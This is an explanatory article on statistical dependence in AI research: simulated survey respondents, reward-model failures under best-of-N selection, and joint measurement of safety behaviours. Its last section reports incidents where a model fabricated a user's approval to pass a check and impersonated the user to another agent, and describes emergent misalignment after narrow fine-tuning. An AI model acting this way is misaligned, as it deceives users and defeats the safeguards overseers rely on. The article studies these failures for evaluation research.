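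Their advice on research priorities still holds despite this objection. They argue that a technique with unusual failure modes can be worth more than a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. Suppose an existing set of safeguards fails completely in 1.2% of cases, always because of the same shock. Adding a safeguard that fails in only 2% of cases doesn't lower that rate if the 2% includes every case where the others fail. Adding one that fails in 30% of cases, independently of the shock, lowers the rate to 0.36%.

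## Simulated survey respondents with the wrong correlations

Surveys are slow and expensive, so researchers and companies have started asking language models to answer in people's place. The model gets a short description of a person, such as their age, job and political party, and answers as if it were that person. A few hundred descriptions make a simulated population, which researchers can use to try out new questions, plan the size of a real survey, or replace the real survey.

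Researchers usually check such a simulation one question at a time, comparing the share of simulated respondents who choose each answer with the share in a real survey. Suppose half of a real population is satisfied with life, and the same half is happy. A simulation in which only the dissatisfied half is happy would pass the check on both questions, but it would be useless for anything that depends on combinations of answers, such as sorting respondents into types or adding several answers into a score.

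Many simulations also get the marginals wrong, even when the averages look good. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models how many packs of instant noodles a shopper would buy under 12 promotions, and compared the answers with an unpublished Korean survey from 2010. Across the promotions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average quantities had a correlation of 0.77 with the human averages. But its distributions were more than twice as far from the human ones as those of a baseline that used the overall human distribution for every promotion. A study of dependence in simulated surveys therefore has to separate wrong correlations from wrong marginals.

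### Correlations across ten groups

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of making a model answer like members of a particular group. Persona prompting adds an instruction, for example to answer as a person born and raised in Germany. Demographic fine-tuning trains a version of the model on text from the group, here taken from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. Both methods used Phi-3 Mini, which has fewer than four billion parameters. The ten groups were men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, US Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives. For each group, the researchers sampled 500 answers to each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values.

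Fine-tuning matched the marginals better than persona prompting did. The average distance between simulated and human answer distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.198 with fine-tuning and 0.219 with persona prompting. Persona prompting also produced more stereotyped answers. Depending on the group, the persona-prompted model gave the same answer every time on 6 to 17 questions, compared with 0 to 7 for the fine-tuned model.

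The researchers then compared correlations as follows:

1. Calculate each group's mean answer to each question, leaving out 18 questions whose answers have no natural order.
2. For every pair of the remaining 175 questions, calculate the Pearson correlation across the ten group means. This gives 15,225 correlations.
3. Do the same with the simulated answers.
4. Correlate the two lists of correlations with each other. A result of 1 means that the simulation has the same pattern of strong, weak, positive and negative links as the human data.

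| | Agreement with the human pattern | Typical error in a correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Shuffled baseline | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| Split-half ceiling | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The shuffled baseline takes the human group means and shuffles each question's ten values among the groups, separately for every question. This keeps each question's values but removes its links to the other questions, so the baseline shows how data with no structure would score. For the split-half ceiling, the researchers randomly divided the real respondents in each group into two halves and compared the two halves' correlations. The ceiling shows how well a perfect simulation could score, given that the human data are themselves a sample. It is 0.999, so sampling noise in the survey cannot explain the two methods' low scores.

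So the method with the better marginals had the worse pattern of correlations, although its correlations were slightly closer in size. When Williams and colleagues combined the questions into 12 topics, agreement rose to 0.240 for persona prompting and fell to −0.018 for fine-tuning.

However, this isn't strictly a dependence failure. A group's mean answer to a question is a feature of the marginal distribution of that group's answers, so a model that matched all these marginals exactly would also match the correlations exactly. The experiment shows that modest errors on each question can distort how the groups compare. If Germans and Americans differ by 0.05 on some question, errors of 0.1 can easily put them in the wrong order.

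Correlations between group means are also weak evidence about individuals. Germans may be less religious than Middle Easterners and more accepting of divorce, which makes the two answers correlate across groups, even if religious and non-religious Germans accept divorce equally often. The simulation has no individual respondents whose answers could be compared, because the model answered each question separately.

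The ranking of the two methods is tentative for other reasons too. The 95% intervals, 0.08 to 0.10 for fine-tuning and 0.15 to 0.17 for persona prompting, account for randomness in the model's answers but not for the choice of groups. There are only ten groups, and they overlap (a liberal German woman belongs to three). Reversing the order of the answer options also moved Phi-3 Mini's average answers by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers used each order half of the time. A larger model might do better, but it would have to improve greatly to reach 0.999.

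### Language models against a Gaussian copula

Testing dependence between individual answers requires simulated people who each complete a whole questionnaire. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used the real answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about organisational change, engagement at work and job performance. They gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of these employees, each listing 11 details such as age, role and sector. For each profile, the model answered all 68 questions in one go.

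An overall score from 0 to 1 combines the match on single-question distributions, the match on correlations and three other statistics. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored several purely statistical simulations. One of these, a Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 employees' answers, reproduces their marginals and correlations without any information about what the questions mean.

| Source of the answers | Overall score | Distributions | Correlations |
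|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 employees' real answers | 0.886 | 0.996 | 0.923 |
| Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 | 0.824 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| MiniMax-M3, the best language model | 0.814 | 0.713 | 0.764 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, the second best | 0.809 | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Each question drawn separately from the human answers | 0.444 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

The last row has almost perfect marginals but no correlations, so it fails only on dependence. The best language model scored about the same as the copula, and the other 36 scored lower.

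The copula had an important advantage because it was fitted to 163 people's answers to the same questions, while the language models had none of those answers. Fitting a copula requires real respondents, and a researcher who already has that many would gain little from a language model. The score in the top row is also somewhat inflated, because the 100 employees are among the 263 whose answers served as the standard. In a separate test, 53 held-out employees scored only 0.825, though correlations from so few people are noisy.

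The models' typical error was to make each simulated person too consistent. The questionnaires contain 12 subscales, groups of questions about one aspect of a topic, such as performance on one's own tasks. A standard check of whether two subscales measure different things failed for 33% of the pairs in the human data and for an average of 67% in the simulated data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may interpret a profile as, for example, a hardworking person and then answer every question to fit, but they have not tested this explanation. The simulated people also used less of the answer scale. The standard deviation of one person's answers averaged 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for real employees.

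Excess consistency can produce false findings. Among the real employees, those with better attitudes to change were more engaged, and more engaged employees rated their performance higher. The strength of this indirect link was 0.16 among the employees and 0.42 in the median model. Of seven indirect links that were close to zero in the human data, four were statistically significant and larger than 0.10 in the pooled answers of all the models.

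A classifier could tell every model's simulated employees from real ones almost perfectly, but it could not do so for employees simulated with the copula. This difference may not come from dependence, because the classifier could also detect the narrow range of the models' answers. The gap remained when the researchers told models to answer like real people, and when they put real employees' complete answers in the prompt.

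### Training on complete questionnaires

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, changed the training instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Train one model to predict answers to single questions from a respondent's background. This model supplies the marginals.
2. Train a second model on the complete questionnaires of real people. It takes the questions in random order and sees the person's earlier answers each time. This model then generates complete questionnaires.
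3. Give the generated questionnaires different weights, so that the share of each answer matches the first model's prediction, and draw the final sample using these weights.

In an invented example of the third step, the second model generates a population in which 50% are satisfied and 50% are happy, while the first model predicts that 70% are satisfied and 60% are happy.

| Satisfied | Happy | Share before reweighting | Share after reweighting |
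|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 40% | 54.6% |
| yes | no | 10% | 15.4% |
| no | yes | 10% | 5.4% |
| no | no | 40% | 24.6% |

The method leaves every answer unchanged and multiplies each questionnaire's weight by one factor for the satisfaction answer and another for the happiness answer. This changes the marginals but keeps the odds ratio at 16, so the dependence, in Geenens's sense, stays the same.

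Huang and colleagues tested the method on a European survey of human values and an international survey of teachers' confidence in their own teaching. Among other measures, they used Cronbach's alpha, which describes how consistently people answer several questions on the same theme. For r questions with equal variances and an average correlation of c, alpha equals rc/(1 + (r − 1)c). With four questions, alpha is 0.8 if the average correlation is 0.5 and 0 if the questions are uncorrelated.

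The table shows the values survey results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on themes not in the training data. The distances are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are 0 when two distributions are identical.

| Method | Error in Cronbach's alpha | Distance on single questions | Distance on combinations of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on surveys | 0.507 | 0.075 | 0.124 |
| Training on single questions | 0.363 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
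| Training in a fixed question order, with earlier answers visible | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| Training on complete questionnaires, before reweighting | 0.076 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| The same, after reweighting | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Two samples of real people | 0.007 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |

Single-question training and the full method are equally accurate on single questions, both with a distance of 0.024, so comparing them nearly isolates dependence. The error in alpha is 0.363 for single-question training and 0.078 for the full method. Single-question training makes the dependence too weak because the model draws each answer separately, so only the respondent's background connects the answers. Two people of the same age, education and country can have very different values, and each person's answers to related questions reflect their own values.

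Training on linked answers therefore corrected most of this failure. The reweighting mainly corrected the marginals and slightly increased the error in alpha. Across 12 combinations of survey, model and type of test, the full method always had the smallest error in alpha and the smallest distance on combinations of answers. After training on only 1,000 respondents, its error in alpha was 0.066, compared with 0.406 for single-question training, though the distance on single questions rose to 0.054 for both.

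The errors are still well above those between two samples of real people. Huang and colleagues also trained each model only once and measured dependence only between questions on the same theme. Their results therefore do not show whether the method gets correlations between themes right, where other simulations have made dependence too strong.

### Unrelated opinions that correlate too strongly

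In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) used three language models to simulate respondents to three US political surveys from profiles that included party and ideology. The simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as those of real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme of the three models, so greater capability does not seem to fix the problem. But the comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions at once, while the open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, answered them separately.

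Answering separately thus made dependence too weak in the values survey and too strong here. The profile explains both results because it acts as the shared variable V in the one-factor model. When a model draws answers separately, two opinions correlate only through the profile, and their correlation is roughly the product of each opinion's correlation with it. If party has a correlation of 0.3 with each of two opinions, the opinions have a correlation of about 0.09 with each other. A model that exaggerates the influence of party to 0.6 raises this to 0.36. Real people's views on unrelated issues have little in common apart from party, so this exaggeration makes the simulated views too strongly correlated. Real answers to questions on the same theme have much more in common than the respondent's background, and drawing the answers separately loses that extra correlation.

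Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers so that every question had its human distribution, but this did not remove the excess correlation. On one survey, unrelated opinions were still 1.5 times as correlated as in the human data for Qwen and 2.4 times for Gemma. Because every marginal matched, the remaining error was in the dependence.

The usual remedies are to make the model's answers more random, tell it to avoid stereotypes, or give each simulated person a life story. These lower the correlations mainly by adding noise. When real people answered the same questions again after ten days, they switched to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. With the remedies, Qwen's simulated people switched in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. When the researchers forced the answers to be as stable as those of real people, the excess correlations returned. A simulation can therefore have nearly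 correct correlations because too much randomness offsets an exaggerated influence of party.

Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person lasting differences from other supporters of the same party. Each has a level of political engagement, a set of values, and views on particular issues, which might be noticeably more conservative on taxes than those of people with similar politics. The method draws these details at random, without using anyone's survey answers, and makes less engaged people depart from the party line more often. It then makes each person's answers more stable and adjusts the marginals within each party to match those of a separate half of the survey's real respondents.

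The table compares this method with the best alternative when both reach 90% of human stability. The paper reports the total error over all correlations. Dividing this total by the square root of the number of question pairs gives the typical error in one correlation.

| Survey and model | Lasting individual differences | Best alternative | Two samples of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five policy areas, 14 questions, Qwen | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
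| Five policy areas, 14 questions, Gemma | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| General Social Survey, 12 questions, Qwen | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| General Social Survey, 12 questions, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Federal spending, 5 questions, Qwen | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Federal spending, 5 questions, Gemma | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The new method has the smaller error in all six cases, but its lead in the last row is uncertain because it beat every alternative in only 76% of random half-samples of the respondents. Replacing the political details in the prompts with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error on the 14-question survey from 0.18 to 0.22, so the improvement does not come from longer prompts.

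With GPT-6.1-Sol, the researchers could not control the stability of the answers, and the results were mixed. The method did better than the alternatives when the researchers matched only the overall marginals. When they matched the marginals within each party, it did worse than telling the model that real people often hold mixed views. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each departure from the party line equally to every question on that issue, which made a simulated person's answers within the issue too similar.

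## Reward scores and true quality at the extremes

Developers often cannot measure the quality of every response a language model writes, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses to the same prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger N raises the expected score of the returned response, but its true quality can fall, depending on how score and quality are related among the highest scores.

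### Average quality at each score rank

Each response has a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of possible responses to the same prompt that score lower. The selected response, which has the highest score of the N sampled, is in the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, because it falls below the top 1% only if all N responses do. At N = 64, this probability is 47%.

Let Q(u) be the average quality of responses at rank u. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use it to calculate V(N), the average quality of the response that best-of-N returns:

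1. A response at rank u wins if the other N − 1 responses all rank below it, which has probability uᴺ⁻¹.
2. Any of the N responses could be the winner, so the winner's rank has density N·uᴺ⁻¹.
3. Averaging Q(u) over the winner's rank gives

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·uᴺ⁻¹ du.

Gui and colleagues build on the identity, which was already known. It does not involve the marginal distribution of the scores. A fixed source of responses also has a fixed distribution of quality, so two reward models can differ in V(N) only through the dependence between score and quality.

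An extra response changes the result only if it scores higher than the current winner. For any rank u, the current winner ranks below u and the new response ranks above u with probability uᴺ(1 − u), which is largest at u = N/(N + 1). The effect of going from N to N + 1 responses therefore depends mostly on whether average quality Q rises or falls near that rank. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) never has more turning points than Q, so best-of-N can get worse only if average quality falls somewhere as the score rises.

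In this invented example, average quality rises steadily with rank from 0 to 1. A faulty reward model gives the same scores, but the responses in its top 1% are worthless.

| N | Winners from the top 1% | Average quality, sound model | Average quality, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.08 |

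A lemma by Gui and colleagues shows that the damage is limited at small N. If two quality curves differ only in the top fraction δ of ranks, their values of V(N) differ by at most (1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ) times the range of quality, which is at most Nδ times the range. A defect in the top 1% therefore has its full effect only when N is well above 100, and one in the top 0.01% has almost no effect until N is in the thousands.

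Quality can start to fall sooner than that. In the example it peaks at N = 9 or 10, because by then each extra response adds only about 1/N² to quality, while the defect subtracts about 0.01. The defect would hardly affect the results of ordinary reward model tests, since only 2% of pairs of responses include one from the top 1%. The lemma also implies that good results up to some N can never rule out a fall at a larger N.

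### Gaussian, Laplace and heavy-tailed errors

The simplest model of a reward model's mistakes is score = quality + error, with the error independent of quality. Suppose half of the responses are correct (quality 1) and half are incorrect (quality 0). A correct response scores s when its error is s − 1, and an incorrect one does when its error is s. The odds that a response with score s is correct are therefore the error's density at s − 1 divided by its density at s. The table gives the resulting probabilities for three standard error distributions.

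| Score | Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 73% | 62% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 73% | 55% |

With Gaussian errors, the density falls by a larger factor with each extra point of error, so a very high score is almost proof of a correct response. With Laplace errors, the density falls by the same factor with each point, so raising the score beyond 1 adds no further information. With t-distributed errors, an error of 20 is almost as likely as one of 19, so at very high scores the probability that the response is correct falls back toward 50%, the same as for a random response.

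Gui and colleagues prove the same division for any bounded quality. As N grows, average quality approaches its maximum under Gaussian errors, levels off under Laplace errors and returns to the level of random selection under heavy-tailed errors. In the t example, the best N is 11. If even a tiny share of the errors is heavy-tailed and the rest are Gaussian, quality still eventually returns to the random level, though a smaller share means the fall begins at a larger N.

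Earlier work had shown that the error's tail matters in this way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that with independent exponential errors, quality stops improving beyond some score. They also found that score and quality can become negatively correlated among the top scores when the errors follow a power law and have a heavier tail than quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that selecting ever higher scores yields no gain in quality in the limit if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed, but an unbounded gain if the error is light-tailed and quality has no upper bound.

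Kwa and colleagues also studied training with a penalty for departing from the original model. If the scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no penalty and no improvement in quality. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-N avoids this extreme outcome for a broad class of tails, because the expected score grows only like a power of log N. By the theorem of Gui and colleagues, however, quality still returns to the random level under some error distributions in this class.

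### Rising quality with zero tail dependence

If score and quality are jointly normal, their tail dependence coefficient is zero, but average quality still rises with the score. If their correlation is ρ, a response whose score is h standard deviations above the mean has an expected quality ρh standard deviations above the mean. The table shows the case ρ = 0.5.

| Top fraction of scores | Average quality, in standard deviations | Quality needed for the same top fraction | Share of responses reaching it | Correlation within the fraction |
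|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.64 | 24% | 0.21 |
| 0.5% | 1.45 | 2.58 | 9.9% | 0.17 |
| 0.05% | 1.78 | 3.29 | 4.2% | 0.14 |
| 0.005% | 2.06 | 3.89 | 1.8% | 0.13 |

The shares in the fourth column are the conditional exceedance probabilities given earlier for this copula, and they tend to zero. Picking the highest-scoring of 20,000 responses would rarely yield the best one, but it would still yield a much better response than picking at random. Selecting by score can therefore improve quality even when tail dependence is zero.

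Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove this without assuming that the error is independent of quality. When quality and error are jointly normal, expected quality above a score threshold grows in proportion to the threshold, while the correlation between score and quality there shrinks to zero. They call this case benign. Their theorem assumes that quality varies more than the error does, but for normal variables a positive correlation between score and quality is enough.

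A positive tail dependence coefficient does not guarantee good selection. The t copula with four degrees of freedom and ρ = 0.5 has a coefficient of 0.25. As the score becomes more extreme, the average quality percentile approaches 87%, compared with 100% under the Gaussian copula with the same ρ. About 13% of the responses with the most extreme scores are near the bottom for quality, because the t copula also produces extremes in opposite directions. A worse reward model could give its highest scores to a mixture of one quarter excellent and three quarters worthless responses. Its coefficient would also be 0.25, but selecting by its scores would be far worse than selecting at random. The coefficient measures only how often quality is as extreme as the score, whereas V(N) also depends on how bad the other responses are.

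### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. But in 2023, experiments by Gao and colleagues had found that quality fell as models optimised harder for the score. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality, in which case light tails don't guarantee that quality won't fall.

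Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and only responses within one standard deviation of the average receive an error, which is normal with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from these middling responses, because only they can receive a large positive error. As the score rises, expected quality tends to 1, not to 0 as they state, because the best of the noisy responses need the smallest error to reach a given score. Expected quality still levels off at one standard deviation above average, whereas with an independent Gaussian error it would rise without limit.

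Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for bounded quality. If the error is Gaussian and its variance is largest at one particular level of quality, the quality of the response that best-of-N returns approaches that level as N grows. When low-quality responses have the noisiest scores, best-of-N eventually does worse than choosing at random.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the reversal happens if correct and incorrect responses each have normally distributed scores. With means μ and standard deviations σ, the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

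N = exp( (μ_correct − μ_incorrect)² / (2(σ_incorrect − σ_correct)²) ).

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 for correct responses and 1.25 for incorrect ones, this gives about 3,000. Reducing 1.25 to 1.2 raises the result to about 270,000, so small errors in the estimated standard deviations make the prediction useless.

When error depends on quality, a lighter error tail can do more harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which low-quality responses tend to have the largest errors, and average quality falls to its minimum as the score rises. A higher value of the parameter b makes the tail lighter, and average quality shrinks in proportion to the score threshold raised to the power −(b − 1). Doubling the threshold therefore divides average quality by about 4 when b = 3 and by about 16 when b = 5. Predicting quality at high scores requires knowing which responses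 have the large errors, as well as the tail of the error.

### Simulated reward models

Gui and colleagues tested the theory in 162 simulated settings, combining nine kinds of error, six correlations between score and quality, and three distributions of quality. They drew 20,000 sets of responses for each setting, with N up to 512. The main 54 settings used a uniform distribution of quality with a standard deviation of 1. Quality never clearly fell as N grew when the errors were Gaussian or Laplace. When the errors followed a t distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom, quality rose and then fell at all six correlations.

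With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although it must eventually return to the random level. A higher correlation also made quality fall later and by less. For the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best N from 12 to 32 and reduced the later drop in quality from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

Twelve more settings used Gaussian errors whose size depended on quality. When low-quality responses had larger errors, quality clearly fell in four of six settings. In one of them, the scores put 83% of response pairs in the right order, but average quality dropped by 0.60 standard deviations after N = 32. A reward model can therefore rank responses well overall and still fail under heavy selection.

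### A reversal on MATH-500

In a test with real reward models, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Four reward models scored the answers with or without the question. With the question included, accuracy never clearly fell as N grew. The only clear failure occurred when Tulu-3 8B scored answers without the question, and the researchers then tried two more formats to find out why.

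| What Tulu-3 8B saw | Pairs ranked correctly | Accuracy of the top 1% minus the average, in points | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 256, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer only | 58% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 70% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| A different question and answer | 61% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

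Removing the question while keeping the usual chat format did not produce a clear fall, so the missing question alone cannot explain the failure. The answer-only format also presented the answer as if the user had written it, which may have distorted the reward model's scores. The reversal confirms that a falling quality curve leads to falling accuracy, but it came from an artificial input format and provides little evidence of how often reward models fail in normal use.

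### Public collections of scored responses

To see how common such failures are, Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks from PPE, a public collection with 32 responses per prompt from models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was less accurate than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems. In the worst two, accuracy at N = 32 was about 17 percentage points lower than for a randomly chosen response.

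The incorrect programs with the highest scores looked more polished than other incorrect ones. They were about 13% longer and more likely to run without syntax errors and to document the main function. The accuracy of the top-scoring programs also depended on which model wrote them. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, the top-scoring eighth was 13 points more accurate than average for programs by Llama 3 8B and 13 points less accurate for those by Claude 3 Haiku.

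These failures also occurred outside the extremes. The six reward models ranked between 39% and 54% of program pairs correctly, about as well as a coin toss, so an ordinary ranking test would have exposed the failures. Gui and colleagues chose a limit on N using half of the prompts and tested it on the other half. The limit clearly helped in 9 of 130 tests, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA. Low accuracy among top-scoring responses distinguished these nine tests from the others 98% of the time, and poor overall ranking did so 97% of the time. These data contained no clear example of the simulated case, which combined good overall ranking with a bad tail.

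The spread of the highest scores, by contrast, picked out the right cases only 36% of the time, worse than guessing. It describes only the marginal distribution of the scores, which does not affect V(N). This is a reason for caution about methods such as *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), which selects more cautiously when the scores for a prompt have a heavy tail. Hsu and colleagues report gains over fixed selection rules, and their method does not need correct answers. But it can work only where the tail of the scores happens to be related to the scores' errors. Gui and colleagues could not test it on PPE, which lacks data that the method requires.

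PPE also cannot reveal a defect in the top 1% of scores, because it has only 32 responses per prompt. Yano and colleagues looked much further into the tail, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. In 71% of these pairs, correct responses had a higher average score but incorrect responses had a wider spread of scores. Under the Gaussian formula, selection must eventually backfire in such cases. Yet overall accuracy kept rising up to N = 8,192 for four reward models. With the smallest, it rose from 32.6% at N = 32 to 37.3% at N = 8,192.

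One likely reason is that the wider spread came partly from very low scores, which don't affect which response is selected. On the GSM8K mathematics set, incorrect responses had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones under all six reward models tested. Although accuracy rose overall, selection lowered it on some problems, from 15.8% to 3.7% with the same small reward model. Stopping sampling when the formula predicted a reversal raised the 3.7% to 7.9% and left overall accuracy unchanged, while using 28% fewer responses.

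## Measuring several behaviours of one model together

Best-of-N selection depends on how one score relates to one kind of quality. Safety evaluations score many attributes of a model, and the credit record suggests an argument for studying them jointly. The argument has four premises:

1. The failure rates of separate attributes do not determine how often they fail together.
2. Some harms depend on two attributes failing in the same transcript.
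3. Developers mostly report each attribute separately.
4. The dependence between attributes can change when a developer retrains a model or puts it to a new use.

If all four premises are true, a developer could publish an accurate score for every attribute and still miss a change in the risk to users. The first premise follows from arithmetic, but the other three need evidence.

### Two models with the same failure rates

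Suppose an evaluator scores 1,000 transcripts from each of two models, and both honesty and harm avoidance fail in 10% of each model's transcripts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty failures | 100 | 100 |
| Harm-avoidance failures | 100 | 100 |
| Both in the same transcript | 10 | 50 |
| Exactly one | 180 | 100 |
| At least one | 190 | 150 |
| Indicator correlation | 0 | 0.44 |

Model A's failures are exactly independent. Model B has five times as many joint failures, but fewer of its transcripts contain any failure.

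Dependence between failures can matter even when a model rarely fails. If a developer gets one failure rate down to 0.01%, the joint rate can be at most 0.01% too, by the Fréchet bounds, which is a good reason to work on the separate rates first. But across 100 million conversations, that limit still allows anywhere from 0 to 10,000 joint failures.

Which model is worse depends on how harms combine. Let a be the harm from a transcript that fails only on honesty, b the harm from one that fails only on harm avoidance, and D the harm from one that fails on both. The totals are

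model A: 90a + 90b + 10D,

model B: 50a + 50b + 50D.

Model B's total minus model A's is 40(D − a − b). Model B is therefore worse if a joint failure does more harm than the two failures would do separately, and model A is worse if a joint failure does less. If the harm is the same either way (D = a + b), the dependence has no effect on the total.

So the second premise fails if harms simply add up. A joint failure might even do less damage than two separate ones, because a user who notices an obvious lie may ignore the dangerous instructions that came with it. If a company's main cost is reviewing every transcript that contains a failure, model A costs more, with 190 transcripts to review instead of 150.

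D is larger than a + b when one failure disables the protection against the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports two such cases from internal use of Fable 5.1. In one, a destructive operation required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 got past the check by quoting an approval the user had never written. In the other, a second agent refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new agent and, posing as the user, told it that the user had written the review. A permission system blocked that command.

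In both cases, the model used a false statement to get an unauthorised action past a safeguard. Such cases make it plausible that D is larger than a + b for some pairs of attributes, but they do not show how large D is. Anthropic found this kind of behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

### What system cards report

A developer publishes its test results for a new model in a system card. The summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 compares the model with earlier ones one behaviour at a time. According to the summary, Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task, and is less honest under pressure than recent models. The summary contains no figure for how often two of these behaviours occur together. The chapter on the automated audit has separate sections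 for cooperation with misuse, misleading users and other behaviours, as does the card that Anthropic published on 30 June 2026. Other developers may report their results differently.

The audit also produces a score for overall misaligned behaviour, which may already reflect joint failures. A judge that reads a whole transcript can score a lie that hides harm as worse than either the lie or the harm alone. However, an overall score cannot show which behaviours produced it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared a widely used overall misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviours in 104 fine-tuned models. On the paper's scale, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible rate. Of the 1,317 pairs of models with identical overall rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

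Anthropic may already have the data for a joint analysis. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the company's method, describes 2,300 test sessions per model, based on about 1,150 scenarios and scored on roughly 30 dimensions. With little extra work, a developer with all the scores for each session could publish how many sessions failed on both dimensions in each pair (435 pairs for 30 dimensions). Tests that use different prompts for different attributes do not allow this, because no transcript is scored on both attributes.

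### Narrow training that changes many behaviours

Fine-tuning a model on a small specialised dataset can change several behaviours at once. Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Only the models trained on incorrect answers gave misaligned responses when tested on 44 unrelated prompts. One trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

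To look for a common cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They found the features that became more active after the harmful training, then strengthened or weakened each one. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature became more active even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. An evaluator might therefore detect a common cause before any of the failures it produces.

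But the behaviours do not all have the same cause. Strengthening the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Domingues and colleagues also found uneven effects when they fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets. On average, deception rose by 0.43 on their scale, while help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons rose by only 0.04. In Gemma-4-31B, deception also rose by 0.43, but the other seven behaviours changed by 0.07 or less.

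Fine-tuning on matched harmless answers had little effect on average, which is good evidence that the harmful content caused the changes. However, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) provides some evidence of a shared mechanism, since internal activity at three locations in one fine-tuned model could partly replace activity at the same locations in another.

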